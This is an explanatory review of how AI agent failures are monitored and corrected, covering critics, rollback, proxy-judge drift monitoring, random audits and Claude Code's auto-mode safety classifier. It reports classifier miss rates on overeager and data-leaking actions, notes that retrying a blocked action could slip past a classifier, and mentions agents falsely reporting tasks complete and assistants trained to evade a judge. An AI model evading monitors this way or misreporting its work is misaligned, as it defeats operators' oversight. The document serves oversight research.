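### Why the interventions did harm

In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues traced, the agent had solved the task within its first two steps when working alone. On a HotpotQA question about which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer at once, but the critic intervened and Qwen began a search. The search triggered another intervention, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax was especially prone to this. The share of HotpotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

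The critic's AUROC doesn't show how often it raised false alarms. In one run, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 HotpotQA questions, although Qwen alone had answered 58 correctly. The critic must therefore have intervened on at least 36 of those 58, a per-question false-alarm rate of at least 62%. When interventions were made equally often but at random steps, Qwen's success rate was 49%, close to the 51% it reached with the critic.

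Vasudev and colleagues also calculated what a perfect critic would achieve by intervening only on tasks that the agent would fail without help. The table shows this result for HotpotQA with recalibrated rollback. The values of r and d follow from the reported success rates.

| Agent | p | r | d | Cut-off | Actual change | Change with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% | −2.3 points | +7.7 points |
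| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% | −1.6 points | +4.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% | −25.5 points | +4.0 points |

The researchers conclude from the small maximum gain that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well an agent handles correction. The last two columns support only part of this. Even perfect prediction would add just 4 to 8 points, so a larger gain would require a better remedy. But better prediction would limit the damage. A critic with no false alarms would never disrupt a run that was going to succeed, so MiniMax would have avoided its entire loss.

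Rollback also worked less well than starting again. If someone could always pick the better of two complete runs, Qwen's success rate would rise from 57% to 68%. A second run therefore succeeds on about 26% of the questions that the first one fails, whereas rollback recovered 18%. Some of the counted recoveries and disruptions must also be due to chance, because an agent that repeats a task without a critic will sometimes do better or worse.

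The study has other weaknesses. It used only 30 tasks from GAIA, both interventions were deliberately simple, and all the agents ran in one software framework. The authors work at Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. The appendix also lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotpotQA and GAIA. Those counts would leave its success rate almost unchanged, which is inconsistent with the reported losses of 26 and 30 points. The success rates are probably more reliable, because the paper gives them separately for each repetition.

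A software engineering study provides some independent support. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reproduced a method that sends an agent written feedback during its run. The feedback helped a weak agent but lowered a strong agent's success rate, as one would expect if the strong agent had more successful runs for the feedback to disrupt.

### Equal risk, different remedies

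A failure score estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. The operator also needs to know what will happen if someone intervenes. Two runs may each have an 80% chance of failing, one because the agent is searching in the wrong place and the other because it has already destroyed something it needs. Switching to a stronger model could rescue the first run but not the second.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and then tried three options from the same state: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. They scored each option by its result minus its costs, with quitting worth zero. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of state had overlapping failure scores, so no cut-off could separate them.

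Recalibration doesn't help, because it changes the scores without changing how the runs are ranked. In one test it cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score were no better. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping the same inputs and kind of model but training the monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the run would fail. The average loss compared with the best available option fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

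That test used an idealised expert. In a more realistic one, with 300 new tasks and GPT-5.4 taking over, the results were:

| Policy | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose the option with the best predicted outcome | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every run | 100% | 40% |

Part of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to quit, an effect Zhang and colleagues did not separate from that of better handovers. The benefit was also small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help available was for the same model to check its answer and try again. Training requires an environment that researchers can replay, which is easy in a household simulation but seldom possible with a live customer account. Collecting the alternative outcomes also roughly doubles the resources needed for this part of the data.

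### Repairs that helped

Sunny Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a case in which detection clearly led to better results. The agents had to look up figures with tools and report a total. Simple programs recomputed the total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call, so no model had to judge whether the run looked wrong. In 120 runs, the programs caught about 96% of the failures and raised no false alarms on the 63 correct runs.

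The system then returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and ran it again from there. Dubey compared several messages to the agent:

| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another attempt | 16% |
| A general instruction to re-check | 36% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| The finding, with the figures | 36% |

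The first row shows how much luck contributes. Vasudev and colleagues did not make this comparison for their interventions. The message that named the failed check was the only one that still beat luck after correcting for the number of messages tested. It recovered 25 runs and broke none, raising the success rate from 52% to 73%, and used about one extra model call per run.

With no disruptions, the cut-off d/(r + d) is zero, so the repair is worthwhile at any failure rate if we ignore the resources it uses. The checks also raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs collected later, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. But few tasks end in a number that a program can recompute. In a separate test with five kinds of deliberate fault, retrying reliably fixed only one kind, in which the agent had drifted from its goal. When a tool was broken, the second attempt fetched the same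 broken result.

Repairs can also work on less clearly defined problems. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for loops and for reasoning that the agent's observations don't support. When it finds one, it gives the agent a diagnosis and a few lessons from earlier successful repairs. The researchers took 200 points where the monitor had intervened and continued the run from each one twice, once with the guidance and once without. The guided run scored better in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. If the guidance had no effect, about as many guided runs should have scored worse as better.

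The guidance depended on a good alarm. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent averaged a reward of 0.170 alone and 0.468 with the full system. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, the reward fell to 0.136, lower than with no help. One of the competing systems shows how a warning can do harm. It warned agents whenever a page stayed the same after an action, which led one agent to stop a pointless search. In another task, the page had stayed the same because the agent was correctly selecting product options. After the warning, the agent left the page and lost its selections.

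Whether the same alarms help can also depend on the intervention that follows. Wang and colleagues stopped coding runs that seemed likely to fail and restarted them with the same model. Without restarts, the model resolved 66.6% of the software issues. Restarting from scratch gave 66.8%, but allowing the new run to reuse the abandoned run's edits gave 71.8%. The new run started without the old run's reasoning, so it could use sound edits without repeating the mistakes in that reasoning.

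### Matching the intervention to the alarm

The harm a false alarm does depends on the intervention, so Wang and colleagues used separate false-alarm budgets. When the monitor ended runs to save tokens, they allowed it to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For restarts, they allowed 10% or 25%. A 25% budget would be far too high if stopping were final, because it would lower the success rate by about 17 percentage points, but a run that would have succeeded will often still succeed after a restart.

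An invented example shows how far the thresholds can differ. Suppose an agent is about to take an action that would cause 600 minutes of repair work if it turned out to be unauthorised. Ignoring the small cost of intervening when something is wrong, an intervention breaks even when the probability of trouble reaches

minutes lost if nothing was wrong / (minutes lost if nothing was wrong + 600 × share of damage prevented)

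| Intervention | Damage prevented | Minutes lost if nothing was wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks the action and blocks it if it looks wrong | 70% | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Pause and ask the user | 80% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Review by a specialist | 95% | 20 | 3.4% |
| Roll back after the action | 50% | 30 | 9.1% |
| End the run | 90% | 120 | 18.2% |

At the judge's precision of 16.8%, ending the run does more harm than good, but every other intervention is better than doing nothing. If all of them are available, the operator gains most from the second model when the probability of trouble is below about 4%, from the user between 4% and 16%, and from the specialist above that. Without a specialist, ending the run is better than asking the user only above about 66%. To apply these thresholds, the operator has to know the precision at each score, which a cut-off chosen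 only to limit false alarms doesn't provide.

A second check takes little effort, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second judge had the same error rates as the first but made errors independently, 80% of the sessions flagged by both would be bad. Together they would catch 64 of every 100 bad sessions instead of 80. If both judges made the same mistakes, precision would stay at 16.8%. Shared mistakes are a risk when both judges are language models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents that report a task as complete when the system's records show otherwise, and finds that judge models tend to treat the confident closing message as evidence. A second check that used the records directly would avoid this problem.

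Second checks also make human review more practical. At 20 minutes each, the 476 flags from 10,000 sessions would take a specialist about 159 hours. If the specialist saw only sessions that two independent judges had flagged, review would take about 27 hours. A pause during review keeps the other options open, provided it comes before the action.

Rollback can come after the action, but it works only if the action is reversible. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let agents return to an earlier point, restoring both the conversation and the files in the workspace. With both models they tested, agents completed more tasks this way than by carrying on or starting over, but the system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise limits rollback to tools whose state the software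 can restore. Rollback can't undo sending a confidential email, for example. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, consider irreversibility the main issue with agents' mistakes, which can happen "early, confidently, and irreversibly" before any checker catches them. An operator should therefore accept more false alarms from checks before irreversible actions than from checks before actions that rollback can repair.

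### Task success and harm

Most of these experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks or earned more reward, which may not be what an operator concerned about harm wants. If an agent lacks permission to delete a folder, a hint that helps it get past that obstacle raises the success rate but causes the harm the operator fears. Task success is therefore only a surrogate endpoint for safety, and possibly a misleading one.

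In one comparison, Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model review every action and reject those it considered unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks under this review than when it was allowed to carry on, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed about as many. The comparison did not measure how much damage the rejections prevented. A company that fears data loss might reasonably accept the lower success rate.

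The recovery and disruption condition still works if p is the share of runs that would cause harm, but p is then much smaller, because agents cause serious harm much less often than they fail. Suppose 1% of runs would cause harm and the intervention prevents 80% of that harm. If a harmful run counted the same as a spoiled task, the intervention could spoil at most 0.8% of the other runs. If the harm were 100 times as bad, it could spoil up to 81% of them. The operator has to decide how much worse a harmful run is than a spoiled task, and should also count any harm that the intervention itself causes. For example, ending a run halfway through a file transfer may leave neither copy complete.

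Training a monitor for harm also requires different labels. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that existing safety datasets mostly label a whole run as safe or unsafe, although the risk may build up over several steps that each look harmless. A monitor trained on such labels can learn which runs end badly, but the labels don't show the last step at which someone could have prevented the harm.

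## How can checked cases keep the rule reliable once it is in use?

The judge's flags cannot show whether the assistant or the judge has changed. Finding out requires true labels, which someone produces by checking what happened in a session. A specialist who spent 20 minutes on each session would need more than 3,300 hours to label 10,000 of them, so operators look for methods that need few labels or none.

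### Monitoring without new labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapted the risk-tracking method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to problems such as credit scoring, where the right answer emerges only much later. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict from each input how large the main model's error will be. Predicting the error can be easier than the main model's own task. For example, if the main model does badly only on certain groups of inputs, the estimator only has to recognise those groups.

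An operator could average the estimated errors and treat the result as the true risk, but the estimators are too inaccurate for that. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, they explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the estimator only to separate large errors from small ones:

1. On labelled cases from before deployment, choose a cut-off above which a true error counts as large, and another above which an estimated error leads to a flag. Among the pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of flagged cases have small errors, take the pair that catches the most large errors.
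2. On the same cases, measure false flags (flagged cases with small errors) as a share of all cases.
3. In deployment, track the share of cases flagged and subtract the false-flag share from step 2. This gives a minimum for the current share of large errors.
4. Raise an alarm when this minimum exceeds the original share of large errors by more than a chosen tolerance, with margins for sampling error and repeated checks.

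The judge in the running example can serve as the estimator. Before deployment, false flags made up 0.04 × 0.99, or 3.96%, of all sessions. If the judge now flags 7.8% of sessions and false flags have not become more common, at least 7.8 − 3.96 = 3.84% of sessions must be bad. But the judge would also flag 7.8% if the assistant were unchanged and the judge's false-positive rate had drifted to 7.1%. The calculation would still give 3.84%, although only 1% of sessions would be bad.

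The false-alarm guarantee depends on this proviso, which nobody can check in deployment without labels. In the experiments, where the researchers had labels, the proviso held for about half of the shifts. In the other half, the false-flag share usually rose by less than one percentage point. A rise that small matters little when large errors are common, as they could be in these tests, but for an operator who accepts 1% bad sessions, one extra point would double the apparent rate.

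The researchers created thousands of artificial shifts by leaving a group of cases out of the training data and reintroducing it later. They also trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from one American state and applied them to other states and years.

| Shifts | Quantity tracked | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
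| Artificial | Share of large errors | 83% | 11% |
| Other states and years | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |
| Other states and years | Share of large errors | 48% | 1.9% |

In the artificial tests, a shift counted as harmful for a detector if that detector would have raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the list of harmful shifts differed between the two detectors.

These results also come from a more sensitive version of step 4, which counts only the large errors that the estimator flags and compares their share of the total with its original level. That share can rise because the estimator has improved. If the judge's sensitivity went from 80% to 100%, flagged bad sessions would rise from 0.8% to 1% of all sessions with no change in the assistant. The more cautious version, which uses all large errors as its baseline, missed every harmful shift in the house-price data.

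### A few labels to correct the proxy

With a small random sample of labels, the operator no longer has to assume that the proxy's errors stay the same. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a proxy for every case with true labels for a few. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimated risk = average proxy loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − proxy loss) on labelled cases

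In the running example, the true loss is 1 for a bad session and the proxy loss is 1 for a flagged one. Suppose the judge flags 780 of 10,000 unlabelled sessions. A specialist labels another 500, chosen at random, and finds 30 bad ones. The judge flagged 45 of the same 500. The estimate is

7.8% + (6.0% − 9.0%) = 4.8%

The labels alone would have given an estimate of 6.0%. However, the judge flagged 9.0% of the labelled sessions and only 7.8% of the others, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many bad sessions. The formula therefore lowers the estimate.

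The checked sample also shows when the judge has become worse. If the flag rate had risen to 7.8% only because of extra false positives, a typical sample of 500 would contain 5 bad sessions and 39 flagged ones. The estimated rate of bad sessions would be 7.8% + (1.0% − 7.8%), or 1.0%.

The labelled and unlabelled sessions are random samples of the same traffic, so the judge's expected error rate is the same in both and its errors cancel on average. This holds however common the errors are, and even if they change from week to week. It does not hold if specialists label only sessions that users complained about, because the judge's errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere.

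Zhang and colleagues build a monitor by using the estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, in place of the average over fully labelled data. The lower bound on the current risk is still valid at all steps simultaneously, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

In one test, a small Qwen model answered questions from several standard collections, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. The true average risk rose above the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone and at about step 500 with the proxy, so the proxy cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, or by 12%.

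Better judges shortened the delay before the alarm by more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tuned weight on the proxy, the alarm came at step 450 on average, a delay of 170 steps. The default settings in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

### What a poor proxy costs

A noisy proxy adds its own noise to the estimate, so Zhang and colleagues give it a weight, η:

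estimated risk = η × average proxy loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − η × proxy loss) on labelled cases

A weight of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the simple formula. The estimate is correct on average for any weight, as long as the operator sets it before seeing the current step's data. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step, the weight with the least noise is

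η = covariance of true and proxy loss / [(1 + n/N) × variance of proxy loss]

For the judge in the running example, with plenty of unlabelled sessions, this gives:

| | 1% of sessions bad | 5% of sessions bad |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Labels needed at the best weight, compared with labels alone | 87% | 62% |
| Labels needed at full weight, compared with labels alone | 406% | 99% |

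At the best weight, the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 13% if the assistant is acceptable and by 38% if it is unacceptable. At full weight, it barely reduces the number if the assistant is unacceptable, and quadruples it if the assistant is acceptable, because nearly all of the judge's flags are false in that case.

A second cost comes from the range of the estimate. The bound has to allow for the most extreme values the estimate could take. A true loss lies between 0 and 1, but an estimate with the proxy at full weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay that includes this cost. For a true risk of 50%, a limit of 42%, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and the proxy at full weight, it gives the following delays when each bound has its best setting:

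| Correlation between proxy and true loss | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 152 |
| 1 (perfect proxy) | 75 |
| 0.8 | 132 |
| 0.6 | 185 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 338 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 reduces the noise in the estimate, but the monitor is still slower than with labels alone because the wider range outweighs that gain. Every row has the same false-alarm limit, so an operator who chooses a useless proxy waits more than twice as long for the alarm but does not get more false alarms.

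Tuning the weight over time recovers some of the lost speed. In the language-model test, it made the alarm come about 19 steps earlier with the weakest judge and 11 steps earlier with the strongest.

### Which cases to label

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that concentrating labels on the cases the judge is unsure about can backfire when labelling stops as soon as the evidence is conclusive. Neyman allocation, the standard approach, concentrates labels this way to make the estimate as precise as possible for a fixed number of labels.

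SOLD can help a developer decide whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or about the same. A prompt's outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. SOLD draws one prompt at a time for labelling and corrects the judge's average prediction as before. Because some prompts are more likely to be drawn than others, it divides each correction by the prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. If a prompt is half as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling, its correction counts double. This weighting keeps the estimate correct on average.

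This division can produce extreme values. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so that its prediction is 0.985, and the operator labels such prompts at one-twentieth of the usual rate. If the outcome is −1 after all, the correction is

(−1 − 0.985) / 0.05 = −39.7

The test is a betting game in which the gambler may never go into debt. She must therefore keep every bet small enough to survive a label far below the judge's prediction on a prompt that had little chance of selection. These small bets make her wealth grow slowly, even if no such label turns up. SOLD avoids this by giving each prompt a minimum chance of selection, proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

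Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and on real updates of language models, tested with the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The figures are the average number of labels relative to SOLD:

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform sampling, corrected judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Uniform sampling, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
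| Neyman allocation, corrected judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation got worse as the judge improved. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one, because the better judge was confident about more prompts. SOLD needed 518 labels with the better judge.

Uniform sampling with a corrected judge achieved most of the saving, so it is a reasonable default for an operator who wants a simple method. The experiments used a fixed pool of prompts, all available from the start, whereas a deployed assistant keeps producing new sessions whose quality may change. The claim that SOLD needs the fewest draws therefore does not carry over directly. Neglecting cases where the judge is confident is still dangerous in deployment, because a monitor that almost never sends apparently safe sessions for review must either use very cautious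 bets or ignore the possibility that the judge is badly wrong about them.

### When labels arrive late

Banks often learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of proxy indicators detected every change that affected the features of the transactions, but it missed every change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. No method can detect that kind of change from the features alone, and a fraudster who imitates ordinary customers causes it.

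Suppose the assistant in the running example handles 100 sessions a day and labels take 30 days to arrive. If the bad rate rises from 1% to 5%, the operator sees the first label from the new period only after 3,000 sessions. CUSUM with a cut-off of 6.9 then takes about 160 more sessions to raise an alarm, nearly 32 days after the rise. The same rule applied to the judge's flags takes roughly 800 sessions, or eight days.

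The operator can use both. An alarm from the flags is a good reason to have specialists label a random sample of recent sessions without waiting for complaints or other natural outcomes. The operator can wait for their findings before suspending a feature if the possible harm in the meantime is small.

Late labels cause a worse problem when bad outcomes come to light sooner than good ones. If users report most bad sessions within days, but a session counts as good only after 30 days without a complaint, nearly all the labels from the latest week will be bad. Bad outcomes can also be the ones missing. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, missing reports of deaths in the placebo group made the drugs look even more dangerous than they were. The operator can avoid both errors by entering every session into the test at the same age, such as 30 days, whatever its outcome. This makes the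 test slower, but the sessions in it are no longer a biased selection.

### Interventions change the data

Some cases never get a label because the monitor's alarm prevents the outcome. If an agent is about to delete a shared folder and the alarm leads the user to stop it, the log shows an alarm followed by no deletion, just as it would after a false alarm. The monitor therefore appears less accurate as interventions prevent more deletions.

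Recalibration on these records can make a rule steadily stricter. Suppose a fixed threshold stops 5% of acceptable runs, and every month the operator sets a new cut-off that would stop 5% of the runs that finished acceptably. Those runs do not include the acceptable ones that the old cut-off stopped. The new cut-off therefore stops

5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.75%

of all acceptable runs. After ten monthly cut-offs the figure is 40%, although each calibration appeared to meet the 5% budget.

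Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study this problem in medicine in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. One of their examples is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates the probability that a patient will go into septic shock under standard care alone. When the estimate is high, doctors tend to order antibiotics sooner, which may prevent the shock. The hospital then cannot tell whether the prediction was right, because it never sees what would have happened without the antibiotics.

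A hospital can observe the relevant outcome in patients who received only standard care, so it could monitor them alone. But doctors mostly treat the patients with high predicted risk, and the share they treat can change as their trust in the system changes. Suppose 200 patients have a 40% risk of shock and 800 have a 5% risk, and doctors treat only patients from the first group.

| High-risk patients treated | Shock among all untreated patients | Shock among untreated high-risk patients |
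|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9% | 40% |
| 90% | 5.9% | 40% |

If doctors lost confidence in the system and cut treatment from 90% to 50%, shock among untreated patients would rise by half. A monitor that tracks the overall rate could then raise an alarm even though the predictions were as accurate as before.

The last column points to the remedy. Feng and colleagues monitor outcomes at each level of predicted risk instead of the overall rate, and they identify two conditions under which this works with untreated patients alone:

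- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If doctors also consider other factors, such as age, the monitor can compare patients who match on those too.
- Doctors do use information that the monitor lacks, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% may have an actual rate of only 30%, because doctors pick out the sickest for treatment. If the risk in the whole group rises by 10 points, the rate among the untreated also rises by 10 points, and the monitor can detect the change.

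The second condition fails if doctors get better at picking out the sickest patients. The rate among the untreated could then stay at 30% while the risk in the whole group rises. Even when one of the conditions holds, the monitor has little power if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk, because few of those patients go untreated. Feng and colleagues also advise using separate cases to update the model and to monitor it, because using the same outcomes for both can bias the test.

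The researchers applied the approach to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version they left unchanged triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas a version they kept retraining remained well calibrated.

Another possible remedy is to weight each untreated patient by 1 divided by the probability that a patient like that goes untreated. The few untreated high-risk patients then stand in for the many who received antibiotics. Feng and colleagues decided against this because the probabilities are hard to estimate while doctors' trust is changing, and very small probabilities make the results unstable. An operator who chooses at random which sessions to review and which alarms to leave alone knows these probabilities exactly.

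### What random audits can identify

With an acceptable assistant, the judge in the running example flags 476 of every 10,000 sessions, and 80 of these are bad. The 9,524 unflagged sessions include another 20 bad ones. The operator knows only the number of flags. Suppose specialists label a random one in 20 of the unflagged sessions, and the operator does not intervene after a random one in ten alarms and labels what happens.

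| | Sessions | Labelled | Bad sessions found (typical) | Each stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 9,524 | 476 | 1 | 20 |
| Flagged | 476 | 48 | 8 | 10 |

The estimated number of bad sessions is

1 × 20 + 8 × 10 = 100, or 1% of the 10,000

The sample of alarms left alone gives the judge's precision, here 8/48, or about 17%. The sample of unflagged sessions is needed to estimate how many bad sessions the judge misses. Estimating the overall bad rate and the judge's power requires both samples.

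All these estimates are rough. One bad session among 476 is consistent with about 1 to 110 missed sessions in the whole batch, so the judge's power could be between about 42% and 99%. The precision is plausibly between about 7% and 30%. The operator would need to pool many batches to narrow these ranges, and pooling is safe only while the assistant and the judge stay the same.

The alarms left alone also show whether intervening helps. If harm occurs in 17% of them but only 5% of the alarms that led to an intervention, the intervention prevents about 70% of the harm. The operator assigned alarms to the two groups at random, so the only other explanation for the gap is chance.

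The comparison shows only the intervention's net effect on task success. Suppose 80% of the runs left alone succeed, compared with 75% of those interrupted. The intervention might have spoiled 5% of the runs and rescued none, or spoiled 15% and rescued 10%. Telling these possibilities apart would require running the same task with and without the intervention, as in the pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend. Reliably detecting even the net difference of five points would take about 1,100 alarms in each group.

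In the example, not acting on one alarm in ten lets about eight bad sessions per 10,000 go ahead. This is reasonable if the worst result is a wasted run or a change the operator can reverse, but not if the agent may delete the only copy of a file.

A specialist can often label a blocked action from the record, without letting it happen, because whether it was authorised depends on what the user asked for and what the agent was about to do. It is harder to judge whether half-written code would have worked, but the operator may be able to find out by letting a copy of the run continue in an isolated environment.

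If specialists label all 476 alarms from the record, sampling error comes only from the unflagged sessions. This lowers the standard error of the estimated bad rate from 0.33 to 0.20 percentage points. Most of these labels may require no extra work if people already review sessions that raise an alarm.

### When the proxy goes out of date

A new version of the assistant may word its reports differently or use different tools, which can change the judge's error rates. An operator who runs a likelihood-ratio test on the flags then has to re-estimate both flag rates.

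The prediction-powered estimate remains correct on average after an update, because each correction uses labels from current sessions. If the judge has become less informative, the monitor becomes slower. An operator can learn about a new version quickly by labelling a larger share of sessions just after each update, for example one in five instead of one in 20, and returning to the normal share once the estimates settle. The formula weights each label according to the share used at the time.

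Optimisation against the judge is harder to notice. If developers train the assistant to receive fewer flags, it may take fewer unauthorised actions, or take them in ways the judge misses. Suppose the assistant still has 100 bad sessions in 10,000, but the judge now flags only 20 of them instead of 80. Total flags fall from 476 to 416, which looks like an improvement, but the number of bad sessions the judge misses rises from 20 to 80.

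Only the random audit of unflagged sessions can reveal this. With one session in 20 labelled, it would typically find four bad sessions per batch instead of one. It would find four or more in about 57% of batches, compared with only about 2% if nothing had changed. A single batch would therefore often miss the problem, so the operator should combine evidence from several batches with a sequential test. The developers also have to keep the audit labels out of the assistant's training, or they would be optimising against the audit as well.

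## What rules do deployed coding agents follow?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both documented how their coding agents work without asking a person to approve every step. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which by November 2026 was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. OpenAI also monitors whole trajectories of its internal agents, in one case during the run and in another after it.

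### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project run without review. A second language model, the classifier, reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that the agent's arguments and malicious text in files can't influence the classifier's decision.

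The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. An action that passes runs at once, and a flagged action goes to the second stage, where the classifier reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions, including overeager ones that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
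|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions were overeager, adding the second stage would raise the share of correct blocks from about 1% to about 17%.

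The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval from 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

The rates are also for an early version of the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists new categories of blocked actions in at least seven later releases. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate with that result, and a stricter classifier may block more harmless actions.

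### Why one block does not end the session

If errors are independent, a harmless 200-action session has a 55% chance of a wrongful block, as calculated earlier. That chance could be roughly 45% to 65%, because the 0.4% error rate per action was estimated from a sample. If a single block ended the session, the rule would stop about half of harmless sessions of this length, and the first stage alone would stop half of them within eight actions.

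Real sessions may have fewer blocks. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions had a block. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% per reviewed action would produce that share in sessions of 26 reviewed actions, so Gusto's sessions are probably much shorter than 200 reviewed actions, or the blocks are concentrated in a few sessions.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code prompts the user. Approving the action restarts auto mode. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process, which makes a false alarm much more disruptive.

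How often these counters stop harmless work depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which varies with the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests to deploy or maintain software that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed. With independent errors, harmless work would reach the two limits after these average numbers of actions:

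| Harmless actions blocked | Three blocks in a row | 20 blocks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (both stages, Anthropic's traffic) | 15.7 million | 5,000 |
| 8.5% (first stage alone) | 1,800 | 235 |
| 31.9% (ambiguous tasks) | 44 | 63 |

### Retries are not independent

The figure of 15.7 million actions is far too optimistic, because a blocked agent often tries a variation of the same action. The classifier then receives the same user messages and a similar command, so if it misread the user's request the first time, it will probably misread it again.

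Missing settings have the same effect. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote servers already configured for the project. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the classifier blocks pushes to a company's other repositories until someone lists them as trusted. One missing entry can therefore cause a block at every attempt. When the agent retries a network connection, Claude Code can also reuse an earlier refusal for the rest of the user's turn.

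Suppose a session contains 200 separate harmless actions, each with a 0.4% chance of a wrongful block, and the agent retries after every block. The chance of three blocks in a row then depends on how likely a retry is to fail:

| Chance that a retry is also blocked | Harmless sessions with three blocks in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 0.001% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 48% |

The per-action rate is the same in every row, so it cannot tell an operator how often sessions will pause.

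When an agent retries a dangerous action, dependence between the classifier's verdicts makes the action less likely to get through. If the classifier missed each attempt independently with probability 17%, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. If it always gave the same verdict on the same action, that probability would stay at 17%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent, which a retry does not change, so the true probability is probably closer to 17% than to 43%.

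### What the counters measure

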